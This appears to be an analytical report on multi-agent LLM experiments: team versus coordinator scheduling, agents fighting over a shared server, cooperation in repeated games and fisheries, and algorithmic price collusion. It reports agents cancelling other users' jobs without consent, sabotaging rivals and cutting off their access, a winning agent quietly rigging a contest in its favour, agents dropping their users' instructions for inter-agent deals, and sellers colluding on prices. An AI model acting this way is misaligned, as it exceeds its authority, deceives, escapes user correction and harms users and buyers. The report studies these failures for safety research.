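Teams whose agents could not exchange messages reached 7 per cent of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. Messaging closed about 40 per cent of the gap between these teams and the coordinator for Opus 5, and a third of it for Sonnet 5. The researchers chose tasks they considered within a single model's abilities, but a Sonnet 5 coordinator reached only 32 per cent of the optimum, so setting priorities was evidently hard even for one agent that had read every request.

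The researchers assigned the jobs' values themselves, so they rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority. This barely changed the results. The Opus 5 coordinator beat the team in all 22 scenarios with usable data, and the other models' coordinators did so in roughly 18 to 23 of 25.

### Agents that do nothing and agents that cancel others' jobs

In larger teams, most agents never acted on the jobs. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. The average number of Sonnet 5 agents that acted also fell, from 2.6 to 1.6.

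An agent that does nothing leaves its user's jobs running, so it uses up the budget without deciding to. Larger teams scored lower, and their lower scores went along with less participation, later first actions and, above all, more tokens used on jobs that never finished. These are correlations, and the researchers used different scenarios for each team size. When no agent has just changed a job and no message is waiting, the simulation's clock can also jump ahead by up to 90 minutes. In the four-user scenario, such a jump can use 29 million tokens.

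Other agents acted on jobs that weren't theirs, which the software allows. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or paused other users' jobs without agreement or notice 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and never for Opus 5 agents. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This is plausible because cancelling any job early frees tokens for jobs that can still finish. But Viktor would be unhappy to find in the morning that Nadia's agent had cancelled his jobs, even if the group scored higher as a result.

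### What a team lead adds

The researchers then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it just gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in the scenarios with four and eight users. Since advice was enough, the teams seem to have needed a decision about whose jobs came first more than they needed central control.

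The comparison with the coordinator is uneven, however. Every lead was told to put tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. Technical errors also removed many of the Sonnet 5 runs, leaving only 229 of 500 for the advisory lead that ranked jobs by value.

The merge queue shows more clearly what a lead contributes. Four users each want a faulty code change fixed, tested and merged before a release. In the hardest scenario, there are 130 minutes of work for one test machine, which is available for only 105 minutes. The best plan is to merge a security fix, a fix that two customers are waiting for and a repair to corrupted files, and to drop a change needed for a tutorial later in the month.

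Every agent's notes said that not all the changes would fit and that the most valuable set should be merged. Even so, across the three scenarios, the teams merged the more valuable change first in only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs of merged changes, compared with about half for a random order. The coordinators did so in 97 to 100 per cent of pairs. Like the teams, they had no ranking, but they could compare all four users' explanations.

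In the hardest scenario, the shares of the optimum under different instructions, in per cent, were:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator** | 79 | 79 |
| **Peer-to-peer team** | 65 | 55 |
| **Lead without guidance** | 38 | 44 |
| **No lead, agents know the priority order** | 97 | 67 |
| **No lead, agents know the order and the last one stands down** | 83 | 95 |
| **Lead, everyone knows the order** | 45 | 67 |
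| **Lead, everyone knows the order, and the lead drops the last change** | 95 | 96 |

The last four rows rest on four or five runs each, so small differences mean little. But a lead without guidance made both teams worse, and both models did well without a lead once they had the right instructions. Opus 5 agents mainly needed to know the order. Sonnet 5 agents also needed to know that the last change in that order was out, so that its owner would stop using the test machine. (The stated order also hands the agents most of the answer, which a real team might not have.)

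### A clinic where having the facts was not enough

The clinic setting tests whether agents notice that a patient's case is urgent and act on it. The day's calendar is full, so an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone's routine appointment. The agent succeeds if it books the urgent patient before the deadline and the patient it moved gets a new appointment. Each caller has their own agent, so teams have 17 to 52 agents.

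In half of the 24 scenarios, each urgent patient gives all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts arrive over two to five calls. For example, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, rings to postpone next week's blood test. More than an hour later, his daughter rings a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist gave her father an antibiotic the night before. According to his chart, he needs a test on the day he starts any new drug that interacts with warfarin. Neither call sounds urgent by itself, so the scenario works like a small hidden profile.

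The percentages of successful cases were:

| Model | Facts together: coordinator | Facts together: team | Facts scattered: coordinator | Facts scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 5** | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| **Sonnet 5** | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| **GPT-5.6-sol** | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| **GPT-5.6-terra** | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| **Qwen3.8-max** | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

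Scattering the facts hurt most teams badly but made almost no difference to Opus 5 teams, so a lack of information can't be their main problem. When Opus 5 teams missed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run in 80 per cent of cases. In 57 per cent, the agent handling the patient had all of those facts when it last acted. These agents mostly booked the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

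Sonnet 5 teams had both problems. When the facts were scattered, one agent had all the facts for only 47 per cent of the patients the team missed. The agents also tended to offer alternatives to a same-day appointment, such as a place on the waiting list or advice to go to an emergency department.

A coordinator may also find it easier to move an appointment because it made all the routine bookings itself. A team agent may have to cancel another agent's booking, and the software then prompts it to confirm.

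### Why some teams did better in silence

Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0 per cent of cases when their agents couldn't send messages and 69.5 per cent when they could. Qwen teams also did better without messages, succeeding in 80.9 per cent of cases compared with 76.5 per cent. Agents that couldn't send messages could still inform one another through the shared calendar and patient notes. This explains why teams without messages didn't collapse as they did with the token budget, but it doesn't explain why they did better than teams with messages.

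One possible reason is that sending a message ends an agent's turn. An agent that consults a colleague before booking leaves its patient without a slot while other agents carry on. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they ran silent teams only five times per scenario.

GPT-5.6-terra teams were the only ones that did worse in silence, at 63.4 per cent compared with 66.6. Much of this gap may be due to the software, which shut down agents after five empty replies in a row. In the scattered scenarios, this left calls from at least 6 per cent of urgent patients unanswered.

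The researchers tested whether reluctance to move appointments was lowering the teams' success by giving every agent stricter booking instructions. Before ending a call without a same-day booking, an agent had to reread the patient's chart and look for a routine appointment it could move. It then had to book the slot or write down which clinician had said the patient could wait. Agents also had to act on what relatives told them and to book before ending the call. With all these instructions, success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.

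The researchers also tried other combinations, all with the stricter booking rule. Opus 5 teams did about equally well with each. Sonnet 5 teams reached only 82.9 per cent when an instruction not to keep searching for free slots replaced the one about relatives. This fits the earlier evidence that Opus 5 agents mostly had the facts and failed to act on them, while Sonnet 5 agents also failed to bring the facts together.

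Both teams outscored their coordinators under the new instructions, but the coordinators never received those instructions. The score also doesn't count routine patients whom agents moved for someone who wasn't urgent, so stricter rules could have a drawback that it doesn't measure. However, the researchers kept only scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80 per cent during development, which may have favoured the coordinator.

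### Group orders and unread messages

In the last setting, personal assistants fill one shared food cart or make one booking for 4, 8 or 16 people, and one person makes a request that affects the others. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note saying that two gluten-free side dishes are enough for him and that the others should eat properly first. An order that follows his note costs $91.90. Another agent that hasn't seen the note may try to help by replacing his sides with an expensive main course.

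In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. The researchers don't claim that either behaviour caused the failures.

In 94 to 99 per cent of completed orders, the agent that placed the order either served the person who made the request or had been sent a message about it. But in only 47 to 67 per cent did that agent have the request in its context when it placed the order. The software shows an agent new messages only at the start of its next turn, so an agent that fills the cart and pays in a single turn doesn't see messages that arrive during that turn until after it has paid. Agents honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when they had it in context and 19 to 36 per cent when they didn't.

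To see what would help, the researchers reran failed runs under different rules. The percentages that then honoured the request were:

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| **Only a lead can place the order** | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| **An agent must read its messages before placing the order** | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| **The same, plus notes on items and approval from each person's agent** | 78.9 | 72.0 |

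Nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when run again, so the gain from forced reading is about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Having a lead made no difference here, because restricting who can place the order doesn't ensure that the agent placing it has read its messages.

In new runs, house rules against changing other people's items without asking raised the share of honoured requests from 44 to 58 per cent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 per cent for Sonnet 5. But when agents changed another person's items, they still made more than 90 per cent of the changes before receiving any message from that person's agent. A developer who controls the ordering software should therefore enforce such a rule in the software as well as in the instructions.

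### Limits of the evidence

Running every formation through the benchmark's 74 scenarios once takes about 370 hours if the runs go one after another, and results vary so much between runs that one pass isn't enough. The researchers say that most of their colleagues can't yet afford such experiments.

Programs scored all the outcomes from records of what the agents did, but Claude models judged whether agents had consent to cancel others' jobs and whether their claims about people had any support. Nobody checked these judgements against human ones, so the counts of unauthorised cancellations and invented claims are less certain than the gap between teams and coordinators. Reasoning settings also differed between models, so the results are better for comparing formations than for ranking models.

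Using a coordinator isn't always possible either. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent serving several people has to handle private information, different roles and conflicting objectives. Colleagues may be happy to let one agent read all their dinner preferences, but rival companies wouldn't share their plans with a common agent. The paper also cautions that shared workspaces may have no lead, and that groups of agents can form without anyone having designed them.

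### Three agents and one program

The users in *Worse Together* could all accept some compromise, but Anthropic tested agents whose instructions left no room for one. In each episode, each of three copies of a Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same program in a different language. The languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026). The agents worked on a shared server, and none knew at first that the others existed.

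Agents running on every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own programs. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree on a resolution, such as standing down.
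- Not settled: the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. According to a LessWrong post, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, Sonnet 5 came second to Mythos 5 in truces, which suggests that the ability to settle doesn't simply rise with general capability.

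Agents can use force before they reach a truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and negotiated. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster. Measuring the damage done before the truce would show how harmful such episodes were.

The test doesn't show whether the agents clashed because their goals conflicted or because they misunderstood each other. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted by TechRadar, points out that agents can cause a security incident just because neither understands the other's intent or authority. A follow-up test could tell the agents at the start that their users had given contradictory instructions, which would show how much of the sabotage came from mistaken suspicion. Another could remove the agents' power to lock one another out and measure how many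 still reached a settlement.

### Whether giving up a user's instructions is rational

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The Rust agent won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions. Whether this was rational depends on whose welfare counts and what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose each of three users gets 10 if the program ends up in their chosen language, 4 if it works but is in another language, and 0 if the agents keep wrecking one another's work. With a contest that each agent is equally likely to win, each user gets (10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6 on average, so all three should prefer the contest to fighting indefinitely. Even a user whose agent is certain to lose gets 4 instead of 0.

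A fair contest gives users no more in total than a quick victory by force. If one agent quickly locks the others out, its user gets 10 and the other users get 4 each, for a total of 18, the same as in the contest. The case for the contest therefore depends on the damage it avoids and the chance it gives every user.

The contest may not have been fair. The Rust agent proposed it while expecting to win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other users didn't know that a decision was being made, and they lost under rules chosen by a rival's agent.

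The agents were also guessing at what their users wanted. A user whose staff know only Go may have no use for a fast program in Rust, which would make the 4 in the example a 0. An agent can't tell from an instruction to use Go whether the user mildly prefers it or requires it, so it has good reason to ask the user before conceding. Asking takes time, but the rewrite could probably have waited for an answer.

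The best truce for the server's owner is one in which the agents stop, clean up and report that their instructions conflict. The users gave those instructions and may well be able to settle the conflict in a few minutes. Anthropic says that the agents asked a person to intervene in many of the successful episodes. But its definition of a truce also covers contests, and it doesn't break down the 98 per cent, so the figure measures how often Mythos 5 agents stopped fighting, not how often they left the decision to their users.

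The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) warns that a group may lack corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction from people, even if each member has it. The contest shows how this could happen, since two agents that would have followed their users' corrections instead treated an agreement with other agents as binding. To test this, researchers could have a losing user repeat the original instruction after the contest and record whether the agent obeys, keeps to the agreement, or tells the user that the two conflict.

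## How repeated play sustains cooperation and price collusion

The three agents that fought over one program might have behaved differently if they had expected to share a server again the next day. An agent that will meet the same partners again may lose more later than it gains by taking advantage of them now. The prospect of that loss can lead agents to limit how much they take from a shared fishery, but it can also lead sellers to collude on high prices.

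### When a future penalty outweighs a present gain

Take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other agent does. If the agents keep playing, each can follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. It can stand for patience, or for the chance that there will be a next round. Cooperation holds if the payoff from always cooperating is at least the payoff from defecting now and getting 1 in every later round:

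3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 2 now and costs 2 in every round after that. When δ is exactly 1/2, all the later rounds together are worth as much as one present round (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1), so the gain and the loss cancel.

Milder retaliation deters defection only if agents are more patient. Under tit for tat, an agent copies its partner's last move, so a partner that defects once and then cooperates gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. This deters the partner from defecting only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Retaliation also works only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round because neither can be punished afterwards. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

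Sellers face the same choice. Suppose *n* sellers offer identical goods at identical cost, and buyers go to the cheapest. If all charge the price a monopolist would, they share its profit Π and each gets Π/*n* per round. A seller that charges slightly less takes almost all of Π once, after which the others cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything. Holding the high price is better if

(Π/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

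The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. If δ is the chance of another round, the market lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the sellers need to expect at least as many rounds as there are sellers.

Cooperation or collusion can last under these conditions, but it is not guaranteed, because defecting in every round remains an equilibrium however much the agents value the future.

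### Which mechanisms sustain cooperation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four social dilemmas with every combination of partners. In one-off games, all but the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then added mechanisms that can give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. The table gives the average payoff as a percentage of the gain from full cooperation, so 0 is the payoff when everyone defects. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

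| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7 | 2 |
| **Repetition with the same partner** | 59 | 99 |
| **New partners, with each partner's record visible** | 32 | – |
| **The same, plus the records of earlier partners** | 23 | – |
| **Mediator** | 70 | 100 |
| **Contract** | 80 | 100 |

A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. A contract transfers payoffs between the agents. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3. If a contract makes a defector give its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator yields only 1, so cooperating is better. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

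Reputation did poorly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. More history made things worse. In theory it should help, because it lets an agent tell whether a partner defected to exploit someone or to punish a defector.

The experiment does not show whether the models weigh the future as the theory says they should. In the prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to cooperation. But the theory predicts cooperation at all three settings tested, because they are all above the threshold of 0.5 for those payoffs. A 0.3 chance of another round would be a better test, because cooperation should then collapse.

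Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repetition, mediators and contracts can each sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the one-off game, although repetition needs a high enough chance of continuing. Only the players have to prefer the outcome. In a market, the sellers are players and the buyers usually aren't, so the same proof applies to a cartel.

### A fishery that agents share

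GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests cooperation over a resource that regrows, such as fish in a lake. Five copies of a model discuss and choose their catches. Only the most powerful models of the time ever sustained the resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication was key to sustaining it. According to a summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures came from not reasoning about the long-term effects of fishing. One remedy, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), is to do part of that reasoning for the agents by telling them how much everyone can take before the stock shrinks.

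Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery for up to twelve rounds with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The lake holds 100 fish, and the fish left after each round double by the next, up to 100. The group can therefore catch 50 fish a round indefinitely, which is 10 per agent, and each agent needs 7 to survive.

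Fear of running out of fish isn't enough to stop a selfish agent from overfishing. If one agent takes 20 fish instead of 10, the group leaves 40, which grow to 80. To refill the lake, the group can catch only 30 in the next round, so each agent gives up 4. The greedy agent gains 10 fish and loses 4, because the others give up most of the fish needed to refill the lake. Deterring it takes a penalty aimed at that agent, such as a smaller catch later.

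Rehm let some groups write such penalties as short programs, vote on them and play under them. When fish were plentiful, no agent starved in any of the twelve rounds in 75.0 per cent of runs with these laws and 52.5 per cent of runs without them. This difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Without laws, at least one agent survived to the end in 72.5 per cent of runs. The newer models may therefore be better at conserving fish than those of 2024, but the rules differ too much for a direct comparison.

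When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, laws hardly helped. Starvation occurred in every group without laws and in 97.5 per cent of groups with them. Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member to save the rest, but voted them down. In a controlled test, the same removal law passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named who would be removed immediately and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen later. A penalty is a weak deterrent if the group won't impose it when the time comes, although these laws served mainly to reduce the number of agents to feed rather than to deter.

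A reserve of 100 units raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5 per cent, as did letting the agents reason at length. All eleven groups that succeeded with longer reasoning removed members, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with a reserve kept all five agents.

### Changing the reward instead of the future

Developers who train every agent in a group can make contributing worthwhile without any later punishment. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, did this for groups of models that work on a task one after another, each seeing some or all of the earlier answers. They treat the result as a public good, which everyone benefits from whether or not they helped to produce it. Agent *i*'s reward is

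*R*ᵢ = −cost + (ρ/*n*)*C* − penalty + γ(*c*ᵢ/*B*)*C*

Here *C* is the group's score, *c*ᵢ is the score of the agent's own contribution, *B* is the score the group needs, and the penalty applies only if the group falls short. The numbers ρ and γ set the size of the shared reward and the individual bonus.

Suppose there are four agents, ρ is 2, and a unit of effort costs 1 and raises the group's score by 1. An agent that makes this effort gets back only 2/4, or 0.5, through the shared reward, so it does better by leaving the work to others. If γ is 0.6, the group's score is at the required level, and the effort also raises the agent's own score by 1, the last term adds at least 0.6. The effort then returns at least 1.1, which is more than it costs. Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about costs and scores, the only equilibrium is for every agent to make a real contribution.

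The trained groups beat single agents and other cooperative methods on tests of programming, mathematics, general knowledge and language. These scores show that the training works, but they don't measure how much effort the untrained agents were withholding. The method requires someone who can score each contribution and set every agent's reward, so it can't be used with agents that belong to rival owners.

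### Who can see and punish whom

Agents can retaliate only if they see what others did, so it matters how a network connects them. *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (De Curtò and de Zarzà) placed 40 agents on networks where each played its neighbours for 50 rounds, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above. A fixed formula adjusted each agent's willingness to cooperate by combining imitation of neighbours with higher payoffs, the agent's own past payoffs and advice from a language model.

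Cooperation peaked at 80 per cent. When the researchers forced 15 per cent of the agents to defect, it recovered within eight rounds. Cooperation was highest and payoffs were most equal in small-world networks, where most links are local and a few reach across the group. Payoffs were much less equal in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many links.

Much of this result depended on the formula, however. When the language model alone decided how agents changed, cooperation levelled off at 55 per cent, and the forced defections had no effect on it. Agents that ignore defection aren't using the threat of retaliation, and a partner could exploit them. The 55 per cent figure is also the better guide to ordinary LLM agents, because they have no such formula.

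Letting agents see more of each other's choices can make cooperation worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ten copies of a small Qwen model played a public-goods game for twenty rounds. The group did best when agents saw only an anonymous summary of the previous round, without individual choices. Among networks that let each agent see some of the others, the worst had two tight clusters joined by a bridge, and free-riding became entrenched there. Visibility helps most when agents can punish specific free-riders, and one possible reason it didn't help here is that an agent that stops contributing because of one free-rider also hurts the eight others.

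These results come from one small model and one modified system, so they don't establish a best network for LLM agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment with people in which cooperation settled at similar levels whatever the network.

### Two sellers that kept prices high

Sellers in a market cooperate when none of them undercuts the others, though each is tempted to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices, its own sales and its own profit for the last 100 rounds, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with its rival. The agents couldn't communicate and had no information that their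 rivals were software.

Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tried, with 21 runs of each. One prompt repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. The first led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Neither prompt mentions collusion, so a regulator would find nothing in them to object to.

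Fish and colleagues also looked for the threat of retaliation that, in theory, sustains collusion. After a rival lowered its price, an agent tended to lower its own and keep it lower for several rounds. To test whether the prospect of retaliation affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own plan. Because the researchers changed the plan directly, this is stronger evidence than the agent's explanations alone. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them probably explains only part of the high prices.

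GPT-4 is an old model, but an August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning.

### Larger groups, with and without a private channel

By the formula above, collusion should be harder with more sellers. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, each of which had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one told the others in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they read a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

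Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The first clearly is collusion, because the agents made an agreement. Matching prices is weaker evidence, since sellers with the same cost and the same product should also charge the same price under perfect competition. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far the matched price was above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't report the number of runs, so the experiment shows that such agreements can happen, but not how often they do.

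*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often sellers colluded. Three sellers with a cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds, and the lowest price won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices trended upwards or if every sale was at 15 or more.

| Prompt | Runs with collusion |
|---|---|
| **Goal and rules only** | 1 of 5 |
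| **The same, plus advice to value long-term returns** | 0 of 5 |
| **The same, plus a patient, reward-seeking personality** | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that personality and strategy affect the risk of collusion, but there are too few runs to show this. Even if the prompts made no difference, the three collusive runs among the ten in the last two groups would all fall in the same group a sixth of the time. The researchers also say the collusion arose without explicit channels for coordination, but their sellers could broadcast a message to one another in every round. It is safer to conclude that sellers who could communicate colluded in 4 of 15 runs, by a fairly loose definition of collusion.

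That definition is looser than the paper's formal one, which requires that sellers earn more than they would under competition and that none can gain by deviating, because the others would respond. The experiment checks only prices, so it can't show whether a threat of retaliation kept them high.

### Collusion or parallel choices

Similar agents may post the same high price simply because they reason alike, just as they may all defect at once. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides the best evidence on this question. Lee ran four-seller markets for 200 rounds without communication, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. Cost was 1, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, a profit gain of 0 means competitive profit and 100 means monopoly profit.

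| Model running all four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Markets that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1.91 | 79 | 19 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 2.29 | 72 | 19 |
| **DeepSeek Flash** | 1.51 | 24 | 14 |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 2.62 | −15 | 0 |

Some of this is parallel choice, since every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before any of them had seen a rival's price. In four of the twenty Gemini markets, prices then stayed at 3.00, so far above the monopoly price that each seller made less than half of its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave, though any of them could have earned much more by cutting its price.

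Retaliation explains little of what happened later. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. After that, they did so only 22 and 18 per cent of the time. By Lee's demand formula, a seller whose three rivals charge 2.05 could raise its profit from 0.20 to about 0.36 by charging 1.60. If the rivals then returned to competitive prices for good, the cut would pay only when δ was below about 0.56. If they mostly ignored it, it would pay at any δ. High prices therefore seem to have lasted because the sellers stopped looking for better ones. (A large cut might have provoked a stronger response than the small ones that Lee counted.)

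A few experiments could separate the two explanations:

| Change | If fear of retaliation keeps prices up | If sellers only choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide rivals' prices** | Prices fall, because cheating is harder to detect | Prices stay much the same |
| **Force one seller to make a large cut** | The others cut too, and later raise their prices again | The others hardly react |
| **Announce which round is the last** | Prices fall as it approaches | Prices stay much the same |

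The second test needs only one LLM agent and three scripted rivals, so a developer could use it before deployment to check whether a pricing agent habitually retaliates. Asking the agent a single question would also reveal whether it has a fixed opening price. Neither test would show where prices settle in a whole market, because that depends on all the sellers.

Using different models doesn't reliably prevent high prices. Lee found no significant difference, on average, between mixed and single-model markets. Markets with one seller of each model earned almost no more than competitive profit, but those with two Gemini and two Claude sellers earned 92 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make, more than either model achieved alone. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price and earn less than Claude or DeepSeek, whose sellers priced a few cents below it. A regulator who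 blamed the seller that first raised the price might therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

Sellers can also collude without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two sellers chose how much of each of two goods to supply, and they divided the market between them. According to Lee, each withdrew from the good that its rival could produce more cheaply. This specialisation lowers costs, which could be efficient, but it also leaves the buyers of each good with one seller.

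### Why buyers lose when sellers cooperate

As in the earlier example of a cartel, the verdict depends on whether the buyers count. Lee's demand formula gives these values per round for the four-seller market:

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers' total profit** | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| **Buyers' total gain** | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| **Everyone** | 1.35 | 1.16 |

At the monopoly price, the sellers gain 0.48 and the buyers lose 0.66. Each seller has done what its owner asked, and none could do better by changing its price alone if the others are certain to retaliate and the future matters enough. The outcome was even worse in the GPT-5 nano markets, where the average price was above the monopoly level and the sellers earned less than under competition.

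Better reasoning won't necessarily prevent price collusion, because an agent that reasons well about its long-run profit has good grounds to keep prices high. The mechanisms that help agents share a fishery can make collusion worse. A contract that fines defectors would also fine a seller for lowering its price, and the other sellers could use a record of past behaviour to identify whom to punish. Developers who want agents to cooperate therefore have to decide which agents may use such tools together and for what purposes.

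Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Huang and colleagues report that agents may keep exploiting a profitable strategy despite such warnings if nothing enforces them. Lee cites an experiment with pairs of sellers in which a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Closing private channels would stop agents from negotiating price floors the way Anthropic's sellers did, but agents could still read one another's prices on a public board that buyers also need.
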